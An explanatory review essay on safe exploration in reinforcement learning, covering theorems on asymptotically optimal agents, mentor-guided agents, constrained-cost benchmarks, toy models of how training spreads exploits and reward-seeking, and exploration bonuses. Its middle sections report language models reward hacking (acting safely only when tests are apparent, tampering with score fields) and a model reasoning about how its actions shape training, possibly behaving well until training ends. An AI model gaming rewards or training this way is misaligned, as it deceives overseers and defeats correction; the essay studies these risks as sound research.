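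In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call their version of this problem "Heaven or Hell". Suppose an agent knows that one button gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever, while an untried button either gives 1 per step forever or permanently ends all reward. The agent loses 0.5 per step, compared with the best choice, if it avoids the new button when that button is better or tries it when it ends all reward. Without some further assumption, neither exploring nor refusing to explore can guarantee low regret.

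### Why a guarantee of eventual success is dangerous

One response is to demand less of the agent. Asymptotic optimality requires only that the agent eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. An agent stuck in an inescapable trap meets this standard because nothing it does makes any difference.

Write h for everything that has happened to the agent so far, V(h) for the value of its policy from that point on, and V*(h) for the highest value that any policy could achieve from there. Both values are averages of future rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with later rewards counting for less. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

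V*(h) − V(h) → 0

with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning every environment that a computer program could simulate, chance events included. The environment need not be ergodic, and it never restarts. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, proved that an agent can meet this standard. Their agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and because there is only a finite amount for it to learn, its rate of exploration falls towards zero.

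A year later, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, the same three researchers (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved that to have this guarantee, an agent must try everything over and over. Suppose a robot passes a lever every day and has pulled it three times with no benefit. A second world could be identical to the real one until someone pulls the lever a fourth time, after which the robot receives the maximum reward forever. A program could simulate this second world, so the guarantee has to hold there too.

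If the robot never pulls the lever again, it sees the same things and behaves the same way in both worlds. In the second world, it misses the maximum reward every day, so the gap between V* and V never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. The robot therefore has to pull the lever a fourth time, and by the same argument a fifth, and so on without end. The proof extends this to any sequence of actions that a program can specify, started from any recognisable kind of situation that keeps coming up.

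The argument assumes that the agent's value in the real world does not approach 1, a condition Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven". A robot that always received close to the maximum reward would have nothing to gain from the lever, so it could ignore it and keep its guarantee. The condition still allows the robot to receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as this isn't most of what it receives.

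Now suppose that some sequence of actions has at least a small chance, ε, of destroying the agent, and that opportunities to carry it out keep recurring. The agent will carry it out again and again, and its chance of surviving N tries is at most

(1 − ε)^N

With ε at 0.1%, the agent's chance of surviving falls to about 0.005% after 10,000 tries, and in the limit it is zero. The agent can escape destruction only if the opportunities for it run out. This leads to the theorem that, with probability 1, the agent's destruction either happens or becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that from some time on there are no more recurring, recognisable situations in which the agent has a fixed chance of bringing it about. A slightly weaker result holds for agents that are optimal only on average over time, such as one based on Thompson sampling.

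Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They reason that a capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself, so if it loses every way to do so, it has lost a great deal of ability. They add this interpretation to the mathematics. They acknowledge that a chess program can't destroy itself either, and that this doesn't make it any less capable. An agent might also become unable to destroy itself because people had removed the dangers around it.

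### Strong priors and finite lives

The proof works because the agent can't dismiss the possibility that it is in the world with the magic lever. An agent that gives such worlds little or no weight can stop pulling the lever, but it loses the guarantee. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether people could fly if they jumped from high enough up, but never tried it.

Cohen and colleagues work through an example with a Bayesian agent, which starts with a probability for each possible environment and maximises its expected reward. One button always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50% belief that this step never comes. Pressing the second button once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59, so it should explore early. If it presses that button at step 100 and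 still gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the reward will never come. Another try would then lower its expected value to 0.46 at most, so it never presses the second button again.

If the button starts giving reward at step 1,000, this agent never collects it, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its safety depends on its prior beliefs. It would explore for longer if its prior gave more weight to large rewards that arrive late. A prior that left out a real danger would not protect it.

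The theorem also gives no timescale. Suppose an agent tries a risky action with probability 1/t at step t, and each try has a 0.1% chance of destroying it. The agent never stops trying the action, so it is certain to be destroyed eventually. But over the first million steps, it makes only about 14 tries and has a 1.4% chance of being destroyed. The risk does not reach 50% until around step 10³⁰⁰. An agent that explores more often might be destroyed within minutes, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two. For an agent with a finite life, the useful quantities are how many risky actions it will try and how dangerous each one is.

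The theorem rules out an agent that is certain to find the best behaviour in any possible world and is also safe in a world like the robot's. Designers have to give the agent knowledge or help, or settle for a weaker guarantee.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that never explores by itself. It either exploits what it knows or hands control to a mentor, such as a human pilot or surgeon, and learns from what follows. Mentee assigns probabilities to different accounts of how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. At each step, it estimates how much these probabilities would change if it watched the mentor for the next step, the next two steps, and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control.

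Mentee's probability of handing over to the mentor provably falls to zero, and its value in the limit is provably at least as high as the mentor's. As with Inq, there is only a finite amount to learn. Once Mentee can predict what the mentor's policy would earn, it will not keep following a plan that earns less. It can also do better than the mentor by combining what it has seen into a better plan.

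The guarantee assumes that the real environment and the mentor's real policy are both among the possibilities Mentee considers. It doesn't address whether the mentor is safe, so the designers have to ensure that the mentor is. Mentee can still fall into a trap while exploiting if it wrongly believes that an action the mentor never took is good.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever, and reward dispensers stood at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise wandered at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Much of its success depended on the mentor's perfect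 knowledge of the traps, and the test doesn't show how Mentee would do with a mentor who sometimes makes mistakes.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Mentee has to consider every environment a program could simulate, which no real computer can do. Plaut and colleagues use a simpler rule, in which the agent predicts what the mentor would do in the current state, then looks for the most similar state in which it has seen the mentor take that action. If that state is close enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, who demonstrates the right action.

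This requires an assumption called local generalisation, which says that an action that was safe in one state must be nearly as safe in a similar state. The extra risk in state s from using the action learned in state s′ can be at most L times the distance between the two states, for some constant L. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably need the same treatment. If the danger jumped sharply at 3 mm, the agent would need a measure of distance under which the two spots were far apart. The mentor's policy also has to come from a class simple enough to learn.

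Under these assumptions, the agent's average loss per step compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. This holds even though some mistakes are permanent and the agent never starts again. The agent inherits the mentor's faults, because it is compared with the mentor and not with the best possible policy. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an earlier paper by Plaut and colleagues, deals with safety alone. In that paper, the total extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run goes to zero as the run gets longer. This is possible because the designer sets the threshold for asking according to the planned length of the run, so an agent with a longer run ahead of it is more cautious from the start.

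The weakness is how slowly the agent becomes independent. If n numbers describe a state and the run lasts T steps, the bound on the share of steps with a request for help shrinks like

T^(−1/(2n+2))

leaving out constants. For a million steps and n = 1, this is about 3%. For n = 10, it is about 53%, and reaching 3% would take 10³³ steps. A camera image contains thousands of numbers. The result proves that safe and effective learning is possible in principle, but a practical version would need a much more compact description of what makes two situations alike.

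An earlier agent, proposed by Vanessa Kosoy in 2019, avoids the problem of similarity by assuming a finite number of states and taking an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. It can reach the best possible reward even with a mediocre mentor, provided the mentor never does anything unsafe and sometimes picks the best action. But it may need help in every state separately.

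### Starting from what is known to be safe

Designers can also start the agent in a safe set of states. One version of this approach allows only actions from which the agent can probably return. Ray, Achiam and Amodei object in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. For example, a robot following this rule could not pour concrete.

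Other methods start from a few states known to be safe and certify more as evidence of their safety accumulates. Certifying too few states can limit reward, because the best rewards may lie outside the certified area. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) compares a new method of this kind with an older one in a simulation based on Martian terrain. The new method certified 1,979 states and ended with a mean reward of 0.981, while the older one certified 674 and ended with 0.567. The new method never broke the safety limit and the older one broke it once, which is too small a difference to show which is safer.

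*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safe, cautious policy instead of safe states. The policy comes from a simulator or old data. Before each new action, the paper's algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy to the end. If the total is below a fixed budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

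The agent does its riskier experiments inside a learned model of the world, where they do no harm. The model ends an imagined attempt whenever the cautious policy would have to step in, and credits the agent only with the reward that policy would get from there. This pushes the agent to look for better routes that are also safe. The agent also gets a bonus for going where the model is uncertain, because improving the model makes the pessimistic estimate less pessimistic, which allows more actions.

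Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps its expected cost within the budget in every episode and its average regret goes to zero. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the model's error margins are correct, and that the designer knows limits on how sharply the environment can change from one state to the next. It also assumes that the agent is reset after every episode, and the researchers leave learning without resets as an open problem. On a real remote-controlled car that had to get past three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the budget throughout training in five runs.

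### Limits on cost

SOOPER's budget comes from a standard framework called the constrained Markov decision process. At each step, the agent receives a reward r and, separately, a cost c for anything unsafe. The task is to

maximise E [ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E [ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

where d is the limit that the designer sets. Ray and colleagues argue that this is better than subtracting a penalty from the reward. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to ignore the danger, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. The right size is hard to know in advance. A limit states directly how much danger is acceptable.

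The usual way to enforce the limit d is the Lagrangian method. The agent maximises reward − λ × cost, and during training the algorithm raises the penalty weight λ while costs are above d and lowers it while they are below. Since λ may start at zero and rises only when costs exceed d, the agent generally has to violate the limit before it learns to stay within it.

The framework defines which policies are acceptable but doesn't describe how to find one safely. The limit also usually applies to the average cost. With d = 25, a policy that has a cost of 0 in 98% of attempts and 1,000 in the other 2% is within the limit, because its average is 20, even though a cost of 1,000 might stand for a destroyed robot. Someone also still has to specify the costs, so a critic might say that the framework merely moves the problem of specifying what people want from the rewards to the costs. Ray and colleagues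 reply that agents can learn costs, as well as rewards, from human judgements, and that a rule such as not hitting people carries over from one task to the next more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product.

### Safety and reward in simulation

Ray and colleagues introduced OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe-exploration methods. They recommended three measurements: the reward of the final policy, whether that policy keeps to the cost limit, and the average cost over all of training. The last one matters because an agent can behave very unsafely during training and still end up with a safe policy. Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm designed to stay close to the limit at every update, did worse on these tasks than the simpler Lagrangian methods.

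*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent benchmark that runs much faster and therefore allows more repetition. The researchers tested eight algorithms on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each for 500 million steps, usually ten times, with a cost limit of 25 per attempt. The table gives results for four algorithms on two of the easiest-level tasks. In Point Push, the agent pushes a block to a target while avoiding hazards, and in Humanoid Velocity, a two-legged robot runs under a speed limit. The last column covers all 24 combinations of task and level.

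| Algorithm | Point Push: reward | Point Push: cost | Humanoid Velocity: reward | Humanoid Velocity: cost | Limit met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores costs) | 64.5 | 227.7 | 5,376 | 1,153 | 12% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 26.6 | 17.6 | 2,443 | 12.0 | 96% |
| P3O | 47.7 | 26.7 | 1,626 | 19.3 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 64.3 | 24.4 | 228 | 3.1 | 83% |

PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit most reliably but often lost a lot of reward. FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can change the policy, matched the unconstrained agent's reward on Point Push at about a tenth of the cost, but on Humanoid Velocity it was safe mainly because it barely learned to run. P3O, which raises its penalty whenever the agent breaks the limit, most often had the highest reward among the safe policies. Some failures were tiny, since a final cost of 25.1 counts as unsafe.

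Part of the reward that seemed to be lost to safety was lost to poor tuning. In a separate set of shorter runs, making each PPO update more conservative raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Point Push from 25 to 81, while its cost stayed at about 25. There was still a trade-off between safety and reward, since lowering the cost limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by much more than raising the limit to 35 increased it.

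Final scores also don't show how unsafe an agent was during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far costs exceeded the limit during training for PPO-Lagrangian, P3O, FOCOPS and a steadier variant of the Lagrangian method. P3O learned fastest on average but broke the limit most on almost every task. On Humanoid Velocity, its average excess over training was more than 25, so its costs were typically over twice the limit. Three of the four algorithms exceeded the limit there during training, but all four finished within it. On Point Push and another navigation task, every algorithm had noticeable violations. Tomilin and colleagues explain that this is because the agent has to find out which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

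Prior knowledge lets an agent skip some of that. In Wendl and colleagues' simulations, every algorithm started with the same cautious policy and had to adapt to an environment different from the one where that policy was trained. Only SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout training on all five tasks, and its final reward matched or beat that of every rival that also stayed within the limit. *CAPSULE* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on a simulated one-legged robot. A Lagrangian method earned more reward because it broke the safety limits, while CAPSULE, which corrects the agent's actions using a model of the robot trained beforehand, had the fewest violations. Those counts come from test attempts after each update, so they may miss violations during exploration.

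Apart from Mentee's small grid, these simulations have no permanent mistakes. A violation adds to the cost, and the agent eventually gets a fresh start. A low average cost is therefore weak evidence about how an agent would perform where a single failure is final. An agent with a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake in each training attempt has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts.

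## Arguments and models of how exploration affects an agent's goals

An agent that never takes a fatal action never receives a reward for it. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, applied the same reasoning to an agent's goals. He argued that if an agent has never seized control of its reward signal, training has never rewarded it for doing so and therefore has not taught it to want to. Critics replied that enough training on enough different tasks favours whatever earns reward, which could include thinking about reward itself. In 2026 researchers began to turn these positions into mathematical models that experiments could test.

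### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking, or getting high reward by unintended means, is possible because a reward is an imperfect measure of what the designers want. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes several hacks that language models learned in four test environments. The models behaved safely only in situations that looked like tests, overstated the correctness of their answers, copied text to score better on automatic metrics, and altered an exposed score field. In some cases, the normal performance score stayed the same or improved while the hidden shortcut became more common.

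Reward-seeking means choosing actions because the agent expects them to be rewarded, regardless of what the task was meant to achieve. The discussion of *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay on how reward-seeking might emerge, gives the example of a health assistant whose reward is based on its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The assistant could suggest exercise routines, as intended, force the user to exercise (reward hacking), or tamper with the signal to set its own reward as high as possible (wireheading). A reward-seeker might do any of these, depending on which it expected to bring the most reward, and under good supervision it might behave perfectly well. Conversely, an agent that has stumbled on a loophole can keep exploiting it out of habit, with no representation of reward at all.

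### Turner's argument

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Turner focuses on how a press changes the robot's network, whereas textbooks usually say the robot aims to maximise its reward, which here means button presses. A press makes the computations that led to it more likely to run in similar situations. Those computations recognised a piece of rubbish, planned a grasp and moved an arm. The robot may later work out that the button changes its network, but no past reward has strengthened a plan to press it.

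The robot could still have learned to value reward for its own sake, since reward followed every success. Turner answers that many other things accompanied those successes too. If the bin stood in a blue room, blue walls were present at every success, but few people would expect the robot to end up wanting blue walls. When two things have always occurred together, we cannot tell from this pairing alone which one the robot would pursue if it could get only one. Turner's test is a choice between reward without a finished task and a finished task without reward. Turner calls the robot a "reward optimiser" if it reliably takes the reward.

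This seems to conflict with the convergence theorems, but those require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Under that condition, Q-learning converges to the optimal policy, so the robot would learn to press its own button if doing so brought the most reward. Turner notes that if the guarantee applied to people, their estimates would eventually reflect the high reward of a drug on the other side of the world, and they would travel there to take it. Real agents don't explore like this, and one that did would soon destroy itself, much as in Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

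Turner adds that a capable agent may protect the goals it already has. A robot that wants rubbish in bins and understands training can predict that pressing the button would make it press again and neglect the rubbish, so it has a reason to leave the button alone. An accidental press early in training is more dangerous, because the robot does not yet understand the consequences and training would reinforce the press. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

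Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which do not build a model of the environment to plan with. The original essay also left open what would happen if training started from a language model already trained on large amounts of text. In 2025 Turner added a correction saying that this pretraining can supply thoughts about reward from the start. Reinforcement learning may therefore strengthen those thoughts early on, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

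*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a language model that sometimes had such thoughts unprompted, reasoning about how its actions might affect later training. This weakens the comparison with blue walls, because training can strengthen a thought that occurs during a successful attempt. The examples also fit Turner's idea of an agent protecting its goals. GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned that a misaligned action would make similar actions more likely later, and it seemed to be protecting goals that its developers intended. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could also protect them by behaving well until training ended.

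### The case that training selects for reward-seeking

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed in a reply on the Alignment Forum that trained policies are probably not pure optimisers of anything. But he expected that, in an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world, "do what I expect to earn reward" would tend to outperform "try to complete the task", because it also earns reward when the grader is wrong. Gradient descent would then favour it over time. Incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition.

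This objection is stronger for ordinary grading errors than for the robot's button. Designers may be able to keep an agent away from the hardware that stores its reward, but not easily from a grader that sometimes accepts wrong answers, because that grader scores every attempt.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, answered that the order of events matters. If reward and task completion agree in the first few examples, the agent may come to want the completed task, the reward, or some of both, and it is hard to predict which. By the time reward and task completion diverge, the agent may already be capable enough to act on its earlier preference. Byrnes also thought Christiano underrated the importance of incomplete exploration, since an agent that explored perfectly would eventually drop an anvil on its own head.

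Turner separately replied to the claim that selecting for reward must produce an agent that wants reward. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet people mostly pursue other things. And if the goal in a training task is the only red object, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. The second argument stops working once an attempt earns reward without reaching the goal, because the update then no longer favours goal-reaching and reward-seeking equally. Even then, a successful hack may strengthen only a narrow habit, such as editing a particular test file, rather than a general desire for reward.

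Some agents are built to pursue reward. They predict the reward each possible plan would bring and choose the plan with the highest predicted reward. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent of this kind, maximises reward, but doubts that it resembles anything people will train. He suspects that much depends on how much of an agent's computation is search when it makes a decision.

Seth Herd, who formerly researched how reward shapes human decisions, argues that this leaves out the systems that matter most. People plan when a decision is important, and Herd expects highly capable AI systems to do so too. People seem to be a counterexample to the idea that systems that plan will pursue reward, because they sacrifice themselves for those they love, and many say they would refuse a machine that simulated a perfectly rewarding life. Herd replies that people do pursue reward but estimate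 it badly. In his view, the thought of abandoning their family is so vivid that it outweighs everything the machine offers. This explanation is hard to test, because a bad enough estimate could account for almost any choice.

An agent that plans also depends on exploration, because it usually learns to predict reward from its own experience. The robot's data fit "rubbish in the bin brings reward" and "pressing the button brings reward" equally well. A planner with the first belief would leave the button alone, while one with the second would press it at the first opportunity.

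Several respondents complained that few alignment researchers still made the mistake Turner attacked. One suggested distinguishing what the training algorithm optimises from what the trained policy pursues. With that distinction, the disagreement is over how quickly, and under what conditions, selection for reward changes the policy's aims.

### A simple model of competing strategies

Suppose each attempt at a task follows one of several strategies. Strategy i makes up a share pᵢ of attempts and earns an average reward rᵢ, and r̄ is the average over all attempts. If training increases each share in proportion to its size and to how far its reward exceeds the average, then

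dpᵢ/dt = η pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where η is the learning rate. Dividing both sides by pᵢ gives the growth rate of ln pᵢ, which is η(rᵢ − r̄). The average r̄ is the same for every strategy, so it cancels when we compare two of them, and the logarithm of the ratio pᵢ/pⱼ changes at the constant rate η(rᵢ − rⱼ). Each share is therefore proportional to

pᵢ(0) × exp(η rᵢ t)

with all the shares scaled to add up to 1.

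Say that an intended strategy starts at 20% of attempts with a reward of 0.7, and an exploit starts at 0.1% with a reward of 1.0. The rest of the attempts fail and earn nothing. The intended strategy starts 200 times as common, and the gap in reward is 0.3, so the two draw level when

ηt = ln(200) / 0.3 ≈ 17.7

| Learning rate × time | Intended strategy | Exploit | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
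| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 79.9% |
| 5 | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 17.7 | 50% | 50% | almost 0 |
| 25 | 10% | 90% | almost 0 |

If training stopped at 10, the agent would mostly do what its designers wanted, but more of the same training would lead it to mostly cheat.

The exploit's starting share affects the crossing point only through its logarithm. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer, at one attempt in a million, moves the crossing point from 17.7 to 40.7. Raising the intended strategy's reward from 0.7 to 0.9 instead moves it to 53, because the gap in reward shrinks to 0.1. If there is no gap, the exploit never catches up. The model thus covers both Turner's case, in which an exploit with a share of exactly zero stays at zero, and Christiano's, in which an exploit with any positive share and a higher reward eventually wins.

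Real updates are more complicated. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on why language models' strategies become less varied in this kind of training, derives an update with the same basic form. A response's probability changes in proportion to its current probability multiplied by a term for how much training favours it. That term also reflects updates to other responses, so the simple model is accurate only if the term behaves like the strategy's own reward advantage.

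### When nobody samples the exploit

Some analyses of learning are based on the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe the growth of competing types in a population. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi point out that these analyses often average away random effects, including those of random exploration. These effects can decide what happens to rare strategies.

If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 rollouts is

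1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000 ≈ 0.1%

In the other 99.9% of such runs, the exploit never appears, so its reward cannot increase its share. In the rare run where it appears once, it makes up one rollout in 1,000, a thousand times its true share, so the first push toward it is about a thousand times larger than the average formula implies. The formula correctly describes the average over many runs but not any individual run.

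The exploit has an even chance of appearing within about 693,000 rollouts, and would appear about ten times on average in ten million. Assuming that the agent never tried it is therefore much safer for a short run than for a long one. Even in a short run, an unseen exploit may become more likely if training rewards something similar. For instance, an agent that learns to edit one test file may become more likely to edit another.

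### Starting conditions

Geodesic, an AI safety research group, studied how a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning affect what it learns afterwards. Its toy model gives each strategy an adjustable score and uses the ordinary policy gradient, which changes the score by

pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

The push on a strategy's score is now multiplied by its share pᵢ, so a rare strategy starts low and its score also rises slowly. In the worked example, the first push on the intended strategy's score is about 130 times the push on the exploit's. The intended strategy reaches 90% of attempts when ηt is about 14, compared with 5.5 in the exponential model. The exploit's share falls to about 0.002% before it recovers, and the two shares don't become equal until ηt is roughly 200,000.

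The exploit still dominates eventually, but a real run might stop long before then. The gap between 17.7 and 200,000 comes entirely from how the update treats rare strategies, so neither number is a forecast for a real language model. Practical training methods also rescale their updates in ways that neither model includes.

Geodesic's policy-gradient model can also widen an early lead between strategies with the same reward. In the exponential model, a strategy that starts twice as common as an equally good one stays twice as common. In the policy-gradient model, training reinforces the more common strategy more strongly, so the ratio keeps growing as long as some worse strategy remains. When Geodesic simulated training on finite samples, even two strategies that started equally common diverged, because one appeared more often by chance in the first few batches and later training increased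 its lead. Larger batches and smaller steps made the final results less varied.

Geodesic also modelled a choice between faithful work and hacking. The imagined AI could solve 80% of its tasks faithfully, while its hack always earned full reward. When both strategies started out equally common, training led to hacking. When hacking started out rare, the AI first learned the faithful strategy and switched to hacking only under much longer optimisation. With finite samples, some starting points that looked safe in the averaged equations led to hacking in some runs, because the hack happened to appear early.

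In the most direct application to goals, the AI chooses between motives instead of actions. One motive is ineffective and usually fails the task. An aligned motive and a misaligned one succeed equally often in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Because these two earn the same reward, whichever is more common at the start comes to dominate. Geodesic ran three versions with different starting mixtures. All three behaved identically during training, but only the version that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well in new situations.

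This suggests that designers should care about which reasons a model already tends to act on before reinforcement learning begins, since those are the reasons it will explore. But the result covers only one task, and it depends on the motives being separate and equally well rewarded and on how the model represents its policy. Geodesic offers the models as illustrations and proposes ways to test them on language models. For example, researchers could train a model to call software bugs "goblins" in its reasoning, vary how often it does so, and then reward it only for solving problems. If the habit's final frequency did not depend on its starting frequency, the prediction of lock-in would fail for that model and task.

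### More tasks and a shared motive

*Physics of RL* considers an agent that trains on many different tasks at once. A trick for one task may be useless in the next, but working out what the grader rewards could help in all of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses a family of goals that includes reward-seeking, and makes a similar informal argument that a goal that applies in every context may be reinforced in more situations.

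The model classifies each rollout by whether the agent reasons about reward. For each task, it tracks how often the agent does this and how well the agent performs with and without such reasoning. The more the agent uses either approach, the faster its performance with that approach improves, and progress on one task partly carries over to similar tasks. The agent can eventually reach perfect performance with either approach.

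On a single task, reward-seeking can outcompete direct skill in two ways. It may earn more reward from the start and spread before direct skill catches up, or it may start out earning the same and improve faster. Either way, it has to spread before direct skill is nearly perfect, because after that thinking about reward has no advantage and its share stops growing.

Training on more tasks speeds up learning of whatever carries over between them. If every other task contributed 5% as much as direct practice, an agent training on 100 tasks would learn about six times as fast on each (1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95). Direct skills may benefit too, but *Physics of RL* finds that reward-seeking prevails over them with enough extra tasks, provided it starts with a performance advantage and carries over at least as well as they do.

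The "toy scaling law" gives the number of different tasks training must include before reward-seeking dominates. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks are needed. The relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so the required number of tasks grows roughly as a power of how rare reward-seeking is. If the power were one half, reward-seeking that was 100 times rarer would need ten times as many tasks. The pattern persisted in simulations where tasks varied in difficulty and in how similar they were to one another.

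*Physics of RL* acknowledges that the model relies on strong assumptions. It treats reward-seeking as a single quantity that is either present or absent in a rollout, and it assumes that getting better at a task directly does not improve performance when the agent also thinks about reward. One commenter objected that the model ignores the effort that reasoning takes. If thinking about the grader adds effort on top of the skill each task requires anyway, training might just improve the skill. The same commenter noted that arithmetic also helps with many tasks but is not a form of reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore favour useful general abilities, and the model cannot show that it would favour reward-seeking over them.

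*Physics of RL* proposes building small language models in which researchers can set the important quantities. They would first make reward-focused reasoning common enough to study and give it a measurable advantage on some tasks. Training on one task at a time would show whether its share rises along the predicted S-shaped curve, and whether it rises faster when the advantage is larger. Training on several tasks together would show whether reward-seeking can become dominant from a lower starting probability. If it could not, despite having an advantage and transferring well between tasks, the central prediction would be wrong.

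### Measuring what training favours

Many traits can spread during training for reasons that are hard to see from the final model. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It aims to measure the pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can change the cause of a misaligned trait instead of only suppressing the trait afterwards. The paper tests the framework on several training set-ups and models.

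The exponential model gives a simple example of such a pressure. If a share p of rollouts has some trait, that share changes at the rate

η p (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Suppose 10% of a model's rollouts mention the grader, and these earn an average reward of 0.8 while the others earn 0.7. The formula gives an initial growth rate of 0.009η. If researchers measured much faster growth, something else would have to explain the difference, such as training on other tasks that also strengthened the habit. A reward advantage would not prove that mentioning the grader caused the higher reward, because the model might mention it more often on easy tasks.

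Researchers could also test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* by measuring how this pressure changes as training becomes more varied. They would need to keep the total number of rollouts fixed, because otherwise an increase in reward-seeking might come from more training rather than more variety. If 10,000 rollouts are split evenly over ten tasks, training can reinforce a trick that works on only one task in at most 1,000 rollouts. With 1,000 tasks, that number falls to ten, but training can still reinforce a strategy that works on every task in all 10,000. If reward-seeking did not increase as the range of tasks widened, that would count against the hypothesis, provided that reward-seeking earned more reward and carried over between tasks, and that training ran long enough for it to spread.

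Tests of whether reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking have so far given mixed results, which a later section examines. Apollo Research and OpenAI found an increase, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find one in the open model Olmo 3.

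## Experiments with agents rewarded for reaching new states

Most experiments on directed exploration take place in simulators, where an agent can easily practise for billions of steps. For years, researchers judged new methods largely by one 1984 video game, Montezuma's Revenge. The player guides an explorer through rooms full of traps, and the first level has 24 rooms.

The explorer starts on a platform in the first room, and a key hangs on the far side. To get it, the explorer must climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and on to a ledge, climb down a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb a third ladder. The explorer loses a life if it falls too far or touches the skull. Getting the key scores 100 points, and carrying it back up to one of two locked doors scores another 300. Nothing before the key scores any points, so the game is hard for the same reason as the combination lock.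 Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent acting at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million.

The original deep Q-network (DQN), which explored with epsilon-greedy, reached human level on many Atari games in 2015 but scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where an average human player scores 4,753. Exploration was only part of the problem, since even random play occasionally finds the key. Later agents with stronger learning methods and no special exploration averaged about 2,500.

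Researchers measure experience on Atari in frames. The console shows 60 a second, so a billion frames is about 193 days of non-stop play.

### Counting visits

Exploration bonuses apply the principle of optimism, which has strong guarantees in small problems. The agent learns from the game's reward plus β times a novelty bonus, where β sets the bonus's weight. If there are few enough states to list, the bonus can be 1/√N, where N is the number of earlier visits to the state. In Atari games, exact screens rarely recur, so N is almost always 0.

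Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a "pseudo-count". They trained a density model, which assigns each screen a probability based on the screens the agent has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen just before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model simply kept a tally, with N visits to this screen out of n in total, the two probabilities would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these equations for N gives

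N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

An unfamiliar screen changes the model a lot and a familiar one hardly changes it. If the probability rises from 0.002 to 0.0025, the pseudo-count is about 4. If it rises only to 0.00201, the pseudo-count is about 200. The agent may never have seen either exact screen before. The bonus, with β included, was

0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

which is 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.025 at a pseudo-count of 4 and 0.0035 at 200.

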